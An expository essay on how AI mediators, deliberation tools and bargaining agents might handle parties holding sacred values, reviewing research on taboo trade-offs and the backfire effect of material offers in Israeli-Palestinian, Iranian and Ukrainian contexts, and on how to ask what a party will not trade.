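# AI mediators and negotiators facing parties who hold sacred values

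## What sacred values are and where AI systems meet them

A sacred value, which psychologists also call a protected value, is one that its holder says may not be traded for money or other material benefit, however large. The Lakota Sioux, a Native American people, regard the Black Hills of South Dakota in this way. The US government has claimed ownership of the hills since 1877, and the Sioux, though impoverished, have angrily resisted offers of hundreds of millions of dollars in compensation (Atran and Axelrod, 2008, *Reframing Sacred Values*). The Sioux say their claim to the land is a claim to their identity as a people.

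AI systems now take part in negotiations, and many work by finding trades. They estimate how much each side cares about each issue and search for a package that leaves everyone better off. Given the Black Hills dispute, such a system would probably propose a payment too. The government has money and wants an undisputed title, while the Sioux are poor and do not hold the land. If the system assigns the hills a high but finite value, a large enough payment exceeds that value and looks like a gain for both sides. But in experiments in the West Bank and Gaza, adding a material benefit to a deal over a sacred issue hardened the opposition of people who rejected any trade, a result known as the backfire effect.

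### Definition and properties

Baron and Spranca (1997), in *Protected Values*, define protected values as those that resist trade-offs with other values, especially economic ones. They trace these values to deontological rules, which forbid or require an act whatever its results. Lim and Baron, who restate the theory, give the examples of not killing and not harming the environment. Someone who holds such a rule cares about their own part in a transaction as well as its results. The Sioux refusal of money for the Black Hills fits this account well. They lack the hills whether or not they take the money, so judged by consequences alone, refusing costs them a fortune and preserves little beyond a legal claim, but it also keeps them from taking part in a sale.

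*The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues, 2000) defines a value as sacred when a moral community treats it as having "infinite or transcendental significance", so that members may not compare it with ordinary goods, let alone exchange it for them. Baron and Spranca focus instead on the individual. Sacred values often come from religion, but they need not. The paper's examples include racial equality for social democrats and individual autonomy for radical libertarians. The communal definition matters in negotiations because a delegate who would privately accept money in exchange for a sacred value still answers to people who would call the deal a betrayal. Tetlock and colleagues add in a footnote that a community's stance is an expressed preference, which its members' choices may contradict.

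A sacred value is defined by people's refusal to trade it. Atran and Axelrod doubted that raising the bounty on Osama bin Laden to fifty million dollars would sway people on the Afghan–Pakistan frontier, where the Pashtun code of honour obliges hosts to protect a guest at the risk of their own lives. This was a conjecture, but it shows the difficulty for any method that works by raising the price.

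The difficulty is partly mathematical. In the simplest bargaining model, a party's gain from a deal is a weighted sum, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …, where each x is what the party receives on one issue and each w is how much it cares about that issue. Suppose a party loses 1,000 points by giving up a piece of land and gains 0.001 points for each dollar it receives. Any payment above a million dollars then leaves the party better off, and the negotiators only have to agree on a price. But if the party refuses at every price, no finite number of points can represent its loss. Iliev, Sachdeva and colleagues observe that such a person acts as if the value had infinite utility, and add that infinite utility may not be a coherent idea.

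Assigning infinite value creates a problem when outcomes are uncertain. If losing a holy site counts as minus infinity, a plan with a 1% chance of losing it and a plan with a 50% chance both score minus infinity. The model cannot rank them, though any guardian of the site could. A rule about acts avoids this problem by excluding certain deals and letting the party rank the rest in the ordinary way. This suggests that a designer could filter proposals instead of using a very large weight, although the theory is about human judgment and was not developed for bargaining software.

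Baron and Spranca also expect people with protected values to be insensitive to quantity. Someone who holds that people must not destroy ancient forest may judge the loss of a small stand as harshly as the loss of a large one, because the rule forbids destroying any amount. The evidence for this insensitivity is mixed. In *Are Morally Motivated Decision Makers Insensitive to the Consequences of Their Choices?*, Daniel Bartels and Douglas Medin assessed preferences in two ways. One design replicated the earlier finding that people with protected values attend less to consequences than other people do. In the other, people with protected values were more sensitive to quantity. A system that uses insensitivity to identify sacred values could therefore classify the same person differently depending on how it assesses their preferences.

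The remaining property is anger at the proposal itself. Tetlock and colleagues use the term moral outrage for a mixture of harsh judgments about the proposer's character, anger, contempt, and a wish to punish, which can extend to bystanders who tolerate the proposal. They explain this outrage by arguing that some commitments require people to deny that a comparison is possible, so that "to compare is to destroy". A parent who works out what a child is worth in money, for example, has failed as a parent, whatever the answer.

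Some policy makers doubt that any value is sacred in this strong sense. Nobody can give all their time, energy and wealth to one cause, so everybody makes trade-offs somewhere, and a refusal may be a posture or a way of holding out for more. Atran and Axelrod concede that politicians exploit sacred values for votes and prestige, but they object that one can redescribe any refusal after the fact as holding out for some greater reward, such as eternal glory, and that doing so predicts nothing. This objection seems right, but it doesn't cover the simpler suspicion that the party wants a better price. If that suspicion is correct, opposition should soften as the offer rises, which experimenters can test.

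### Routine, taboo and tragic trade-offs

A routine trade-off sets one tradable good against another, such as money against a house. A taboo trade-off sets a sacred value against a material one, such as a child's life against a hospital's budget. A tragic trade-off sets two sacred values against each other, as when two children need the same donor liver.

Between 1991 and 1994, Tetlock and colleagues recruited students from campus political groups and compared their reactions to routine and taboo trade-offs. The routine ones included buying food or a lawyer's services, and the taboo ones included buying and selling votes, body parts and adoption rights for orphans. On an outrage index built from seven-point scales, the routine transactions averaged 2.68 and the taboo ones 4.48. Libertarians scarcely minded the taboo transactions, while Marxist socialists took more offence than the other groups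 even at the routine ones.

A designer therefore cannot write a fixed list of goods that must not be traded. Tetlock and colleagues borrow an explanation from the anthropologist Alan Fiske that people find a trade taboo when it applies market pricing to a relationship based on another principle, such as sharing within a family, obedience to legitimate authority or equality between voters. Software that converts every issue into a common score applies market pricing to all of them, including those where the parties would find it insulting.

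In another experiment, 228 participants read about Robert, a hospital director. In the taboo version, he could spend $1 million to save Johnny, a five-year-old who needed a liver transplant, or spend it on equipment and salaries. In the tragic version, he had one liver for two equally sick boys. The researchers also varied how long he took to decide and what he chose.

In the taboo version, participants were more outraged at Robert when his decision was slow and difficult (an average of 4.48) than when it was quick and easy (3.23). In the tragic version the pattern reversed, with averages of 3.18 for the slow decision and 4.37 for the quick one. Participants in the taboo version held deliberation against Robert even when he made the choice they wanted and saved Johnny. Outrage averaged 1.51 when he saved Johnny at once and 3.43 when he did so only after much deliberation.

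Many AI systems lay out their reasoning, and these numbers suggest that doing so could help or harm depending on the kind of choice. A cost-benefit table comparing a shrine with a development grant might offend the parties even if the system recommended leaving the shrine alone, while careful, visible deliberation between two sacred claims might earn respect. Both points are inferences, since the participants judged a fictional human administrator, and people may hold software to a different standard or blame whoever deployed it.

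Withdrawing a taboo proposal may not undo its effects either. Tetlock and colleagues asked students how willing they were to join a campaign against the sale of adoption rights. Half answered before seeing the list of taboo trades and half answered after. Liberals averaged 4.35 out of 7 when asked before the list and 5.68 when asked after it, while conservatives averaged 4.48 and 5.46. The researchers call this moral cleansing, in which people who have merely contemplated a taboo trade look for a way to reaffirm what it threatened. The students were stating intentions about a fictitious ballot measure, but the direction of the effect should worry a mediator who floats ideas to see how the parties respond.

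### Some terms from negotiation

Roger Fisher and William Ury popularised the distinction between positions and interests in 1981, and Atran and Axelrod take it as their starting point. A position is what a party demands, and an interest is the reason for the demand. When Egypt and Israel negotiated over the Sinai peninsula in 1978, Egypt demanded all of it and Israel wanted to keep a part. Egypt's interest was sovereignty over its own territory, and Israel's was to keep Egyptian tanks away from its border. Their positions conflicted, but the settlement met both interests by returning the whole peninsula to Egypt and demilitarising large areas of it.

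The no-deal outcome is what each party gets if the talks fail. Suppose a farmer can sell a tractor to a dealer for $10,000, and a neighbour can buy a similar one elsewhere for $13,000. Neither should accept a price worse than their alternative, so they could agree on any price from $10,000 to $13,000. If the dealer offered $14,000, no price would suit both, and the farmer should sell to the dealer. This calculation assumes that both parties judge a deal by what they receive, but a party with a sacred value may choose a no-deal outcome that leaves it far poorer, as the Sioux have done.

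Logrolling means trading issues so that each side gives way on what matters less to it. For example, two towns might disagree about water rights and the route of a new road. Each divides 100 points between the issues by importance. The upper town gives 70 to water and 30 to the road, and the lower town does the reverse. Splitting both issues evenly is worth 50 points to each town. If the upper town gets its way on water and the lower town on the road, each gets 70. Finding such trades is tedious for people when there are dozens of issues, but software is good at it.

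Suppose the upper town's preferred route runs through the lower town's burial ground. The lower town has to fill in the same form, so it gives the road 95 points and water 5. The form records the town's refusal as a number, so a program that can add cash to the package will look for a sum worth more than 95 points. If the burial ground is sacred, every deal that sends the road through it is outside the range of possible agreement, whatever the payment. Other routes may still be within that range, and so may water, which the towns can keep trading over in the usual way.

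### Three roles for AI

An AI mediator helps disputing parties reach agreement without representing any of them. Australia's National Legal Aid launched one, amica, in 2020. Separating couples enter details of their property and circumstances, and the software suggests how to divide what they own. Most of this involves routine trade-offs. Cases are harder when a disputed item has a market price but one partner would never think of it as something with a price.

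In AI-assisted deliberation, a group holds the discussion while AI summarises views, ranks statements or drafts common positions. In 2025, local leaders in Bowling Green, Kentucky, invited residents to propose and vote on ideas for the area's future, and used Google's language models to help sort and summarise the replies. Even if such a tool never proposes a trade, it can do damage in a divided community by summarising "we will never accept this" as a strong preference, which makes the refusal look like something a good enough offer could overcome.

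A delegated bargaining agent negotiates on behalf of one person or organisation, its principal. Its mandate sets what it may offer, accept, refuse or refer back. Walmart, for example, has used an agent from the company Pactum to bargain with suppliers over commercial terms. If an agent makes a taboo offer, it does so in its principal's name, and the other side will probably direct its anger at the principal.

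Negotiators also use AI in ways that fit none of these roles. Kirill Dmitriev, Vladimir Putin's special representative for foreign investment and economic cooperation and one of Russia's negotiators in the talks over Ukraine, described one to journalists on 27 November 2026. According to the Russian business news agency ПРАЙМ's *ИИ помогает готовиться к международным переговорам, заявил Дмитриев* (2026), he said that AI certainly helps in preparing for talks. He explained that one can load data into a model, ask what an agreement might look like, and then ask how to make it reflect the Russian position more fully and with better arguments. He added that nobody should rely on the models alone and that people must always check the results.

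ПРАЙМ's account is about international negotiations in general. Ukrainian outlets connect Dmitriev's remarks to peace terms. For example, РБК-Україна's *У Путіна зізналися, що користуються ШІ для підготовки до переговорів з Україною* (2026) presents them as a description of how he prepares for talks with Ukraine, and notes that he did not specify which models he uses. The quoted remarks are about questions one can put to a model, so it is unclear from them how much a model has shaped any actual draft.

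Even on the fullest reading, this is one side preparing, not mediation. The model helps Russia state its concerns, and Dmitriev and his colleagues do the negotiating. None of the questions in Dmitriev's reported remarks is about what Ukraine would refuse to trade. A draft can become more persuasive to the people who wrote it and still require the other side to give up the one thing it will not.

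## What happened when material benefits were offered in real conflicts

The evidence for the backfire effect begins with experiments in the West Bank and Gaza. Earlier studies of sacred values had mostly given North American undergraduates invented scenarios. The students shifted their commitments fairly easily, and some researchers concluded that the values were only "pseudosacred" and that people would give them up if offered enough. Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007), in *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, tested this with people whose own homes and claims were in dispute.

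The team ran its experiments within surveys of 601 Jewish Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students. Half the students identified with Hamas or its smaller ally, Palestinian Islamic Jihad. All three groups matter to any peace agreement. A Palestinian state would require many settlers to leave their homes, the refugees claim a right to return to land inside Israel, and most Palestinian suicide bombers had been student members of Hamas.

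### The deals

All the participants opposed the compromises they read about, but the moral absolutists rejected any trade over the issue, whatever the benefit to their people. The others, whom the researchers call non-absolutists, strongly disliked the concessions but did not rule them out in every circumstance. Among settlers, 46% were absolutists who said that Jews may never cede any of the Land of Israel. Among students, 54% treated both Jerusalem and the refugees' right of return as sacred. More than 80% of the refugees treated the right of return as sacred.

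Each participant then read one of three versions of a hypothetical peace deal, chosen at random. A third read a deal in which their side gave up something important for peace. Another third read the same deal with a material benefit added. The rest read it with a symbolic concession added, in which the other side gave up or recognised something at a cost to its own sacred values. The researchers worded these concessions to leave the material terms unchanged.

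One deal that settlers read began "Israel would give up 99% of Judea and Samaria", the biblical names for the West Bank. In the version with a material benefit, the United States "would give Israel 1 billion dollars a year for 100 years". In the symbolic version, the Palestinians would give up their claim to a right of return. Students read a deal in which Palestinians would give up sovereignty over East Jerusalem. In the version with a material benefit, Israel would pay every Palestinian family "1,000 U.S. dollars a year for 10 years".

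| Readers | What their side gives up | Added benefit | Symbolic concession |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settlers | 99% of the West Bank | The US pays Israel $1 billion a year for 100 years | Palestinians give up their claim to a right of return |
| Settlers | Israel recognises the right of return as historically legitimate but admits no refugees; a Palestinian state takes 99% of the West Bank and Gaza | Israelis live in peace and prosperity, without war or terrorism | Palestinians recognise the Jewish people's right to the Land of Israel |
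| Refugees | The right to return to homes and lands in Israel | The US and EU pay Palestine $1 billion a year for 100 years | Israel gives up what it believes is its sacred right to the West Bank |
| Refugees | Palestinians recognise the Jewish people's right to Israel; refugees settle only in the Palestinian state | Palestinians live in peace and prosperity, without fear of Israeli violence | Israel recognises the right of return as historically legitimate |
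| Students | Palestinians recognise the Jewish people's sacred right to Israel | Israel pays Palestine $1 billion a year for 10 years | Israel recognises the Palestinians' right to a state and apologises for the wrongs done to them |
| Students | Sovereignty over East Jerusalem | Israel pays each Palestinian family $1,000 a year for 10 years | Israel formally renounces its claim to a sacred right over the West Bank |

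The added benefit was money in four of the deals and a life free of violence in the other two. The researchers counted both as the same kind of benefit, and absolutists reacted to both in the same way. A mediator who had learned to avoid cash offers might well offer safety instead, since few people would call it a bribe. The deals already promised peace without the added benefit, so the promise of a life free of violence partly just described what peace would bring.

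### How people reacted to the added benefit

The researchers measured participants' anger and disgust at each deal, and how much they expected their own side to support violence against it. Because the question about violence is about other people, it is easier to answer honestly in a conflict zone, but the answers are a weaker guide to what respondents would do themselves.

When the deal came with money or safety, non-absolutists were less angry and expected less violent opposition, as an economist would predict. Absolutists were angrier and expected more violent opposition. This difference appeared in every experiment with students and settlers.

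Ginges and colleagues had predicted this result, reasoning that an added benefit makes the taboo comparison between a sacred value and material goods harder to overlook. On this account, an absolutist settler would see giving up the West Bank as a painful loss, but would see it as a sale if Israel were paid to do so.

The split also makes averages misleading. If half of a population softens by one point and the other half hardens by one point, a mediation system that tracked only average approval would detect no change, even though the people most likely to wreck the agreement had become angrier.

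The refugees fit the pattern less neatly. Absolutist refugees reacted like absolutists elsewhere, but the 2007 paper makes no claim about the others. More than 80% of the 535 refugees were absolutists, so at most about 36 non-absolutists can have read any one version of a deal. Sheikh, Ginges and Atran later wrote in *Sacred values in the Israeli–Palestinian conflict* that incentives to give up the right of return had also backfired among people who did not class it as sacred. Perhaps people who would privately consider a trade resent the offer when almost everyone around them treats the issue as sacred. Whatever the reason, a system that questioned each refugee separately and offered money only to those who gave the flexible answer could have caused offence.

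The significance tests were one-tailed, so only differences in the predicted direction counted as evidence. This halves the p-value, the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the added benefit had no effect. The choice is defensible if the researchers made a prediction in advance, and it changes little here. The p-values for the split between absolutists and others were at most 0.0065, which doubles to 0.013, still below the usual threshold of 0.05. The size of the effect is harder to judge because the paper plots scores relative to the overall average and does not state in its text how many points the benefit added.

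Participants were randomly assigned a version to read, so it is fair to conclude that the added benefit caused the extra anger among absolutists. But absolutism itself was not randomly assigned. People who reject any trade may also be more religious or more distrustful of the enemy, and either could explain their different reaction. The students' results give some reason for this worry, because the paper sorts students by their views on Jerusalem and the right of return, yet one of their two deals was about recognising the Jewish people's right to Israel. The absolutist label may therefore identify a kind of person as much as a kind of issue. This uncertainty matters less to a mediator who only wants to know whom an offer will anger than to someone who hopes to calm a dispute by describing the issue in less sacred terms, because that would work only if sacredness itself produces the reaction.

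The deals were also hypothetical, and the outcomes measured were attitudes. No government had made these proposals, and nobody had to leave a home or turn down a payment. Participants could express disgust in a survey without consequence, so they may have shown more anger than they would act on. But a real offer would come with speeches, rallies and accusations of betrayal from rivals, which could make the reaction worse. No participant received a proposal from an AI system, so applying the results to an AI mediator is an inference.

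Ginges, Atran, Sachdeva and Medin returned to the 2007 results in *Psychology out of the Laboratory* (2011), where they write that larger material incentives provoke greater disgust. The 2007 results cannot establish this, because each comparison was between a single benefit and none. The review has better evidence from a 2005 survey in which a representative sample of Palestinians judged whether a family could acceptably be compensated for the death of a "martyr". The sum the family requested was randomly set at 10,000, 100,000 or 1,000,000 Jordanian dinars. Respondents generally found compensation unacceptable, and they objected more to larger sums, whether or not they approved of suicide attacks. Because they were judging a family's conduct, the survey supports the idea that larger sums give more offence but does not show that this holds for peace offers.

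### How people reacted to a symbolic concession

Absolutists were less angry when they read a deal in which the other side also gave up something sacred than when they read the bare deal. The 2007 paper reports the size of this effect on extreme reactions as a multiplier on the odds. The odds are the chance that a reaction occurs divided by the chance that it does not, or p/(1 − p).

An Israeli concession roughly halved the odds that Palestinian students felt intense anger and disgust (odds ratio 0.518), where "intense" means a score one standard deviation above the overall average. A Palestinian concession cut the odds of intense support for a violent response among settlers by three quarters (odds ratio 0.25). Among refugees, an Israeli concession roughly halved the odds of feeling "joy" on hearing of a suicide attack (odds ratio 0.519).

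If 30 people in 100 have the extreme reaction to the bare deal, the odds are 30/70, or about 0.43. Multiplying those odds by 0.518 gives 0.22, which is about 18 people in 100. Multiplying them by 0.25 gives 0.11, or about 10 in 100. Each multiplier describes a different reaction, so the settlers' lower figure is not evidence that they respond better to gestures than Palestinians do.

The settler result is also less secure than it looks. The comparison of average support for violence among absolutist settlers gave a one-tailed p-value of 0.06, which misses the usual threshold even before it is doubled for a two-tailed test, so the case for settlers rests mainly on the extreme reactions. For the 0.25 multiplier, the paper reports a p-value of 0.003, but the Wald statistic of 6.779 corresponds to about 0.009. This is probably a slip, and the result remains significant. For students, the paper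 reports that concessions reduced anger, but not that they reduced support for violence.

Participants who read the symbolic version were no more confident that the two sides would carry out the agreement peacefully and successfully, so greater confidence in the deal is unlikely to explain the concession's effect. In their 2011 review, Ginges and colleagues add that the concessions held no material value for participants in a separate test. They suggest that the gestures worked by making people feel less humiliated by the compromise.

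Absolutists reacted to these deals with less anger, but the experiments do not show that they would have voted for them. Ginges and colleagues argue that small shifts can still matter politically. In the 2006 Palestinian legislative elections, Hamas won 57% of the seats with 44% of the popular vote, against 41% for its secular rival Fatah.

### Iran's nuclear programme

Several of the same researchers next asked whether an issue much newer than the generations-old disputes over Jerusalem and the West Bank could provoke the same reaction. They chose Iran's nuclear programme, which Iranian leaders had been describing as an inalienable right. The leaders had also been comparing the dispute over it to the struggle to nationalise the country's oil half a century earlier.

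Dehghani, Iliev and colleagues (2009) began *Emerging sacred values* with an English-language online survey of 75 Iranians, who passed the link on to people they knew. In the basic deal, Iran would give up its nuclear programme and the United States would drastically reduce its military aid to Israel. Half the participants read a version in which the European Union also paid Iran $40 billion. Because the subject was politically sensitive, the researchers asked participants how the Iranian people would react rather than how they themselves would.

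Only eight participants said that Iran should not stop its programme however great the benefits. When the deal included the money, they predicted less approval (p = 0.054) and much more anger (p = 0.0008). The researchers defended using such a small group by noting that the result matched the earlier findings and that a small sample reaches significance only if the effect is large. But with about four people reading each version, only an enormous observed difference could have reached significance, so a significant result will tend to overstate the true effect. The estimated difference in anger was 4.65 standard deviations, which is hard to believe.

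In a much larger follow-up, *Sacred values and conflict over Iran's nuclear program*, Dehghani, Atran and colleagues (2010) surveyed 1,997 Iranians in Farsi, of whom 1,418 answered questions about nuclear energy and 579 about nuclear weapons. In the basic deal, Iran and Israel would both give up their programmes and surrender their facilities to the United Nations. One variant added $40 billion from the UN, and another added the threat of further UN sanctions if Iran refused.

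On nuclear energy, 193 people, or 14%, held a sacred value. Their reactions to the offer of money and the threat of sanctions did not differ significantly, so the researchers combined those two groups and compared them with the people who had read the deal alone. The combined group approved of the deal less and predicted more anger. The evidence is stronger for anger (p = 0.013) than for approval, where the one-tailed p-value was 0.041, or about 0.08 two-tailed. Because the groups were merged, the paper does not test money separately against the deal alone. It supports only the claim that money and sanctions, taken together, lowered approval and raised predicted anger in this minority.

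Unlike their counterparts in the West Bank and Gaza, the other Iranians did not soften. Neither the $40 billion nor the threat of sanctions detectably changed their approval or the anger they predicted. So the money appears to have had no effect on the majority, while the minority reacted against it.

The backfire effect did not appear for nuclear weapons, although 75 people, or 13%, gave the absolutist answer on that issue too. Dehghani and colleagues suggest that nuclear energy matters more to Iranians' sense of sovereignty. Participants were more likely to call energy a religious duty and a condition of respect, and many Iranian religious leaders had declared the use of nuclear weapons forbidden. This explanation may be right, but the surveys do not establish that the two issues differ. A direct test of whether the backfire was stronger for energy than for weapons gave p-values of 0.067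 for anger and 0.55 for approval. With 75 people split among three versions of the deal, the researchers could also easily have missed a moderate effect for weapons.

A mediator who learns that a party will not trade something does not yet know whether an offer would enrage them. Dehghani and colleagues mention a proposal to make the backfire effect part of the definition of a sacred value. The claim that offers over sacred values backfire would then be true by definition and have no empirical content.

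Participants in both Iranian surveys rated how misleading the deal seemed, and adjusting for their answers did not change the results. This counts against suspicion of a trick as the explanation, though a single rating on a six-point scale is a rough measure of suspicion.

The larger survey was still far from representative of Iran. Respondents were 83% male, their average age was about 30, and 76% had at least a bachelor's degree. Sacred values were more common among respondents in Iran (15.4%) than among Iranians abroad (10.0%), and more common in rural provinces than in the big cities. Because the sample was recruited online and included many educated people and many living abroad, it probably underestimates how many Iranians hold these values.

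Dehghani and colleagues also cited Iran's conduct as support, noting that it had built more nuclear facilities and raised its enrichment level as sanctions tightened. This is weak evidence, because Iran might have expanded its nuclear programme anyway. In 2015 Iran accepted limits on enrichment in return for sanctions relief, under an agreement that let it keep a nuclear energy programme. Iran's leaders could therefore bargain over the size of the programme without giving it up, which none of the deals in the survey allowed.

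### Replications by the same researchers

In their 2011 review, Ginges and colleagues list further replications of the backfire effect among students at Islamic schools in Indonesia, among Indian Muslims over Kashmir, and among Hindus over the Babri Mosque in India. Sheikh and colleagues give a similar list and identify the Indonesian issue as Sharia law. The effect is unlikely to be peculiar to Israelis and Palestinians, given this wide range of religions and disputes.

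These studies come from a narrow range of researchers. Ginges and Atran ran the Indonesian study, Sachdeva and Medin ran the Indian one, and all four took part in both Iranian surveys. Repeated results from one team are evidence, but the team also brings the same habits to each study. The surveys in Iran and the later Palestinian survey by Sheikh and colleagues all identified absolutists with versions of the same question from Baron and Spranca, so any flaw in that question would affect all of them.

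### Evidence from other researchers

Few independent studies have tested the theory. Work by other teams between 2020 and 2026 addresses parts of it, but does not make the central comparison between a deal alone and the same deal with an added benefit, among people who reject any trade. Most of the evidence for the backfire effect still comes from the original research group.

The best independent evidence concerns costs. Dill, Howlett and Muller-Crepon (2024), in *At any cost*, ran an experiment with 1,160 Ukrainians in July 2022, five months after Russia's full-scale invasion. They found that people chose between ways of fighting the war according to whether the outcome was tolerable, and did not weigh that outcome against the number of dead. The same team repeated the experiment between December 2024 and January 2025 with 2,580 people, after publishing its analysis plan in advance, and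 reported the results as Dill, Howlett and Müller-Crepon (2026), in *Do Ukrainians still prefer self-defense against Russia at any cost?*

Each participant saw four pairs of strategies and chose one from each pair. The strategies varied randomly in the territory Ukraine would concede, the civilian and military deaths, the risk of a Russian nuclear strike, and whether Ukraine would end up fully independent, neutral or under a Russian-controlled government. Half the participants saw costs over three months, with up to 24,000 military deaths and a nuclear risk of up to 15%. The other half saw costs over a year, with up to 160,000 military deaths and a nuclear risk of up to 45%.

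The much higher costs did not change the overall results. Participants still categorically rejected a Russian-controlled government. Their resistance to neutrality and to ceding territory had weakened since 2022, but ceding territory still reduced support for a strategy more than the highest death toll or nuclear risk did.

This is good evidence, from a larger sample and a separate team, that people can hold to a refusal almost regardless of the consequences. But the experiments described only the consequences of resisting. They offered participants nothing for giving in, so the results cannot show whether a reward would have angered them. The results are also averages over people who may refuse for different reasons. According to Russia Matters, a website on Russian affairs, only about a third of Ukrainians who oppose territorial concessions call them unacceptable in principle. Most of the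 others doubt that ceding land would prevent another Russian offensive, and have little trust in Western guarantees. A credible guarantee might change their minds, and offering one would be an ordinary move in a negotiation.

Another Ukrainian survey comes closer to testing how people respond to an offer of payment. In Salon's *What would be an acceptable peace in Ukraine?* (2022), Gerard Toal and Karina Korostelina describe interviews with more than 1,800 people in three towns near the front, about half of them displaced by the war. Conceding Crimea for peace was "absolutely unacceptable" to 58.4%, and 67% said the same of conceding the Donbas. When the deal let Russia keep the land it had seized but included financial compensation or a formal apology, more than 80% called it absolutely unacceptable.

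The difference in land alone could account for the higher figure, because the deals covered different territory and the researchers did not randomly vary whether compensation was included. The figure therefore does not establish a backfire effect. The apology did not obviously make the deal tolerable, which fits poorly with the more hopeful half of the 2007 findings, possibly because an apology sounds hollow from a state that keeps what it took. In the 2007 deals, the other side's gesture came with a state for the Palestinians or an end to a claim against Israel.

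There is even less evidence about behaviour. *Moral Obstinacy in Political Negotiations* (2020) reports three experiments in which participants bargained over political policies for real payoffs. People who saw an issue as a matter of moral conviction bargained more aggressively over it. This links moral conviction to behaviour with real stakes, which the peace-deal surveys could not do. It does not show that adding material benefits to an offer makes people bargain harder, and someone with a moral conviction may still be willing to trade it for something else.

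The main evidence on the other side comes from the region where the research began. *Palestinian-Israeli Pulse* (2024), from the Palestinian Center for Policy and Survey Research and Tel Aviv University, reports a July 2024 poll, taken during the war in Gaza, that presented Palestinians and Israelis with a detailed two-state peace package. Khalil Shikaki, who also worked on the 2007 study, co-wrote the report. Only 34% of Palestinians and 25% of Israeli Jews supported the package. The pollsters then told half of each sample about incentives for their own side, one at a time, and asked whether each incentive made them more or less willing to support the package.

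Many opponents of the package said they would be more willing to support it with certain additions. Among Palestinian opponents, 54% said this about Palestinian labourers being allowed to keep working in Israel, and 40% about refugees receiving money, homes and land in the country where they live. Israeli acknowledgement of the Palestinians' historic and religious links to the land, the sort of gesture that did well in 2007, made 37% more willing. Among Israeli Jewish opponents, 46% said they would be more willing if Jews who had to leave Arab countries were compensated, and 46% if Palestinians recognised Israel as the state of the Jewish people.

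These figures appear to show that material offers can help in such a conflict. They are consistent with the 2007 results, in which non-absolutists also softened when a deal improved. The pollsters did not separate absolutists from other opponents, so the totals could hide a minority whose opposition hardened. They also asked people directly whether an incentive would change their minds, which can produce different answers than having people read a single deal and report how angry it makes them. And people may see a work permit as an ordinary term in a long agreement rather than as payment for a sacred thing.

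The response to refugee compensation is harder to explain away. In the survey that Sheikh and colleagues published in 2013, 78% of Palestinians said that their side should never compromise on the right of return, whatever the benefits or losses. In 2024, 54% of Palestinians, counting both supporters and opponents of a package that would let only 100,000 refugees into Israel, said that compensating refugees made them more willing to support it. If the 78% figure still held, at least 32% of Palestinians would belong to both groups, because 78 and 54 add up to 132. There could be no overlap only if the share who reject any compromise had fallen to 46% or less.

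Opinion could have moved that far in more than a decade of conflict. If it didn't, many people who say the right of return is beyond compromise will still look more kindly on a deal that compensates refugees. They may regard the money as owed to refugees for their losses, not as a price for the right itself. The poll cannot distinguish these possibilities. To do that, researchers would have to find people who reject any compromise on the right of return and randomly assign them to see the package with or without compensation.

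## Finding out what a party will not trade, and recording it

Who counts as a moral absolutist depends on which survey question is used, so a mediator who uses an existing question should know what it measures.

### The questions

In *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values*, Baron and Leshner (2000) gave 50 students 13 situations, such as cutting down an old-growth forest or electing a politician who had made racist comments. For each one, students said either that it would be acceptable if the benefits were great enough or that it was unacceptable "no matter how great the benefits". They gave the second answer 57% of the time.

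Someone who holds a firm rule but would break it in an emergency has no good way to answer that question. When Baron and Leshner gave 50 other people much the same list with ten possible answers, participants said in only 38% of their responses that they could not imagine any situation in which the act was acceptable. In another 28%, they said the act was unacceptable as a general rule but people should make exceptions if they were sure enough. The participants and a few of the items had changed too, so the extra answers may not explain the whole drop.

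In their 2013 paper, Sheikh and colleagues asked 1,200 Palestinians whether a compromise would be permissible in extreme circumstances. Of the five possible answers, one allowed a compromise for great benefits and another allowed it "only to avoid some great loss". Baron and Leshner note that some people who would not destroy a forest for economic gain would do so to prevent a loss. If such people were asked only about benefits, they would be classed as absolutists, although they might accept a deal that spared them something worse.

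*Religion, group threat and sacred values* (Sheikh, Ginges and colleagues, 2012) used a third version with young Palestinians. It first said that some Palestinians thought it might be acceptable to give up, for example, the right of return in exchange for great benefits. Respondents could have no objection, say that Palestinians should at least discuss it, or say that they "should not even think about" it. This opening lets respondents express an unpopular view without being the first to do so, and a mediator can use the middle answer to learn whether the issue can go on the agenda. At least 84% chose the strictest answer on each of three issues.

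Asking parties how important an issue is to them is a poor substitute for these questions. Sheikh and colleagues had their 1,200 participants rank eight values, with ties allowed. In the control group, people ranked the values they held sacred only half a place higher, on average, than the ones they did not. Sovereignty over Palestinian airspace and borders ranked last, yet 84% of participants said that Palestinians should never compromise on it. So if a system asks parties to divide 100 points among the issues, a party may give few points to an issue it will not trade.

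The 2012 paper also used a blunter test, developed by the neuroscientist Gregory Berns and others. The paper's 334 American participants chose sides on 31 pairs of statements, which ranged from belief in God to a preference for Macs or PCs, and then said whether they would accept any sum of money to switch. In Berns's own study, a refusal strongly predicted whether people would auction off their position for real money, a behavioural check that the other questions lack. But the Americans refused on 22 of the 31 pairs on average, so the test probably counts many commitments as sacred that nobody would fight over.

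### Asking without naming a price

A test that names money is riskier in a dispute than in a survey of American volunteers paid five dollars each, where it may be fine, because the question itself proposes comparing a sacred value with cash. Tetlock and colleagues asked the students in their campus study how insulted they would be if someone raised taboo trades in ordinary conversation. Students who said they would be insulted also tended to be angry and upset at the trades themselves.

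Tetlock and colleagues expected people to show stronger moral cleansing the longer they contemplated a taboo trade, even one they rejected. Their hospital experiment gives this some support. On a seven-point scale, people who read about a choice between money and a boy's life were more willing to volunteer for an organ-donation campaign (4.88) than people who read about a choice between two boys (4.06). Those who read about the money were more willing when the administrator had agonised (5.33) than when he had decided quickly (4.46). A program that searches for a party's price by asking about one sum after another prolongs the contemplation.

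The researchers could not tell whether participants felt soiled by the idea of such trades or had concluded that support for them was growing. The second possibility should worry a mediator at least as much, since a community asked to put a price on its burial ground may reasonably suspect that someone means to buy it. The experiments produced this reaction with a questionnaire and no actual offer, so a software-generated form could plausibly have the same effect, though the participants were not answering an AI system.

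*What's bad is easy* summarizes Tetlock's research as showing that trade-offs typically become taboo when people are asked to express something they value, such as freedom, in an unfamiliar measure, such as dollars. An interviewer can avoid this by asking about acts instead. The question "Is there anything on this land that an agreement must leave alone?" lets a party refuse without having the refusal tested. An interviewer can also ask a delegate, "What would people here say about a leader who signed this?", to bring in the community the delegate answers to. Both wordings are inferences from the survey research, so a builder should try them on people from the community before using them in a dispute.

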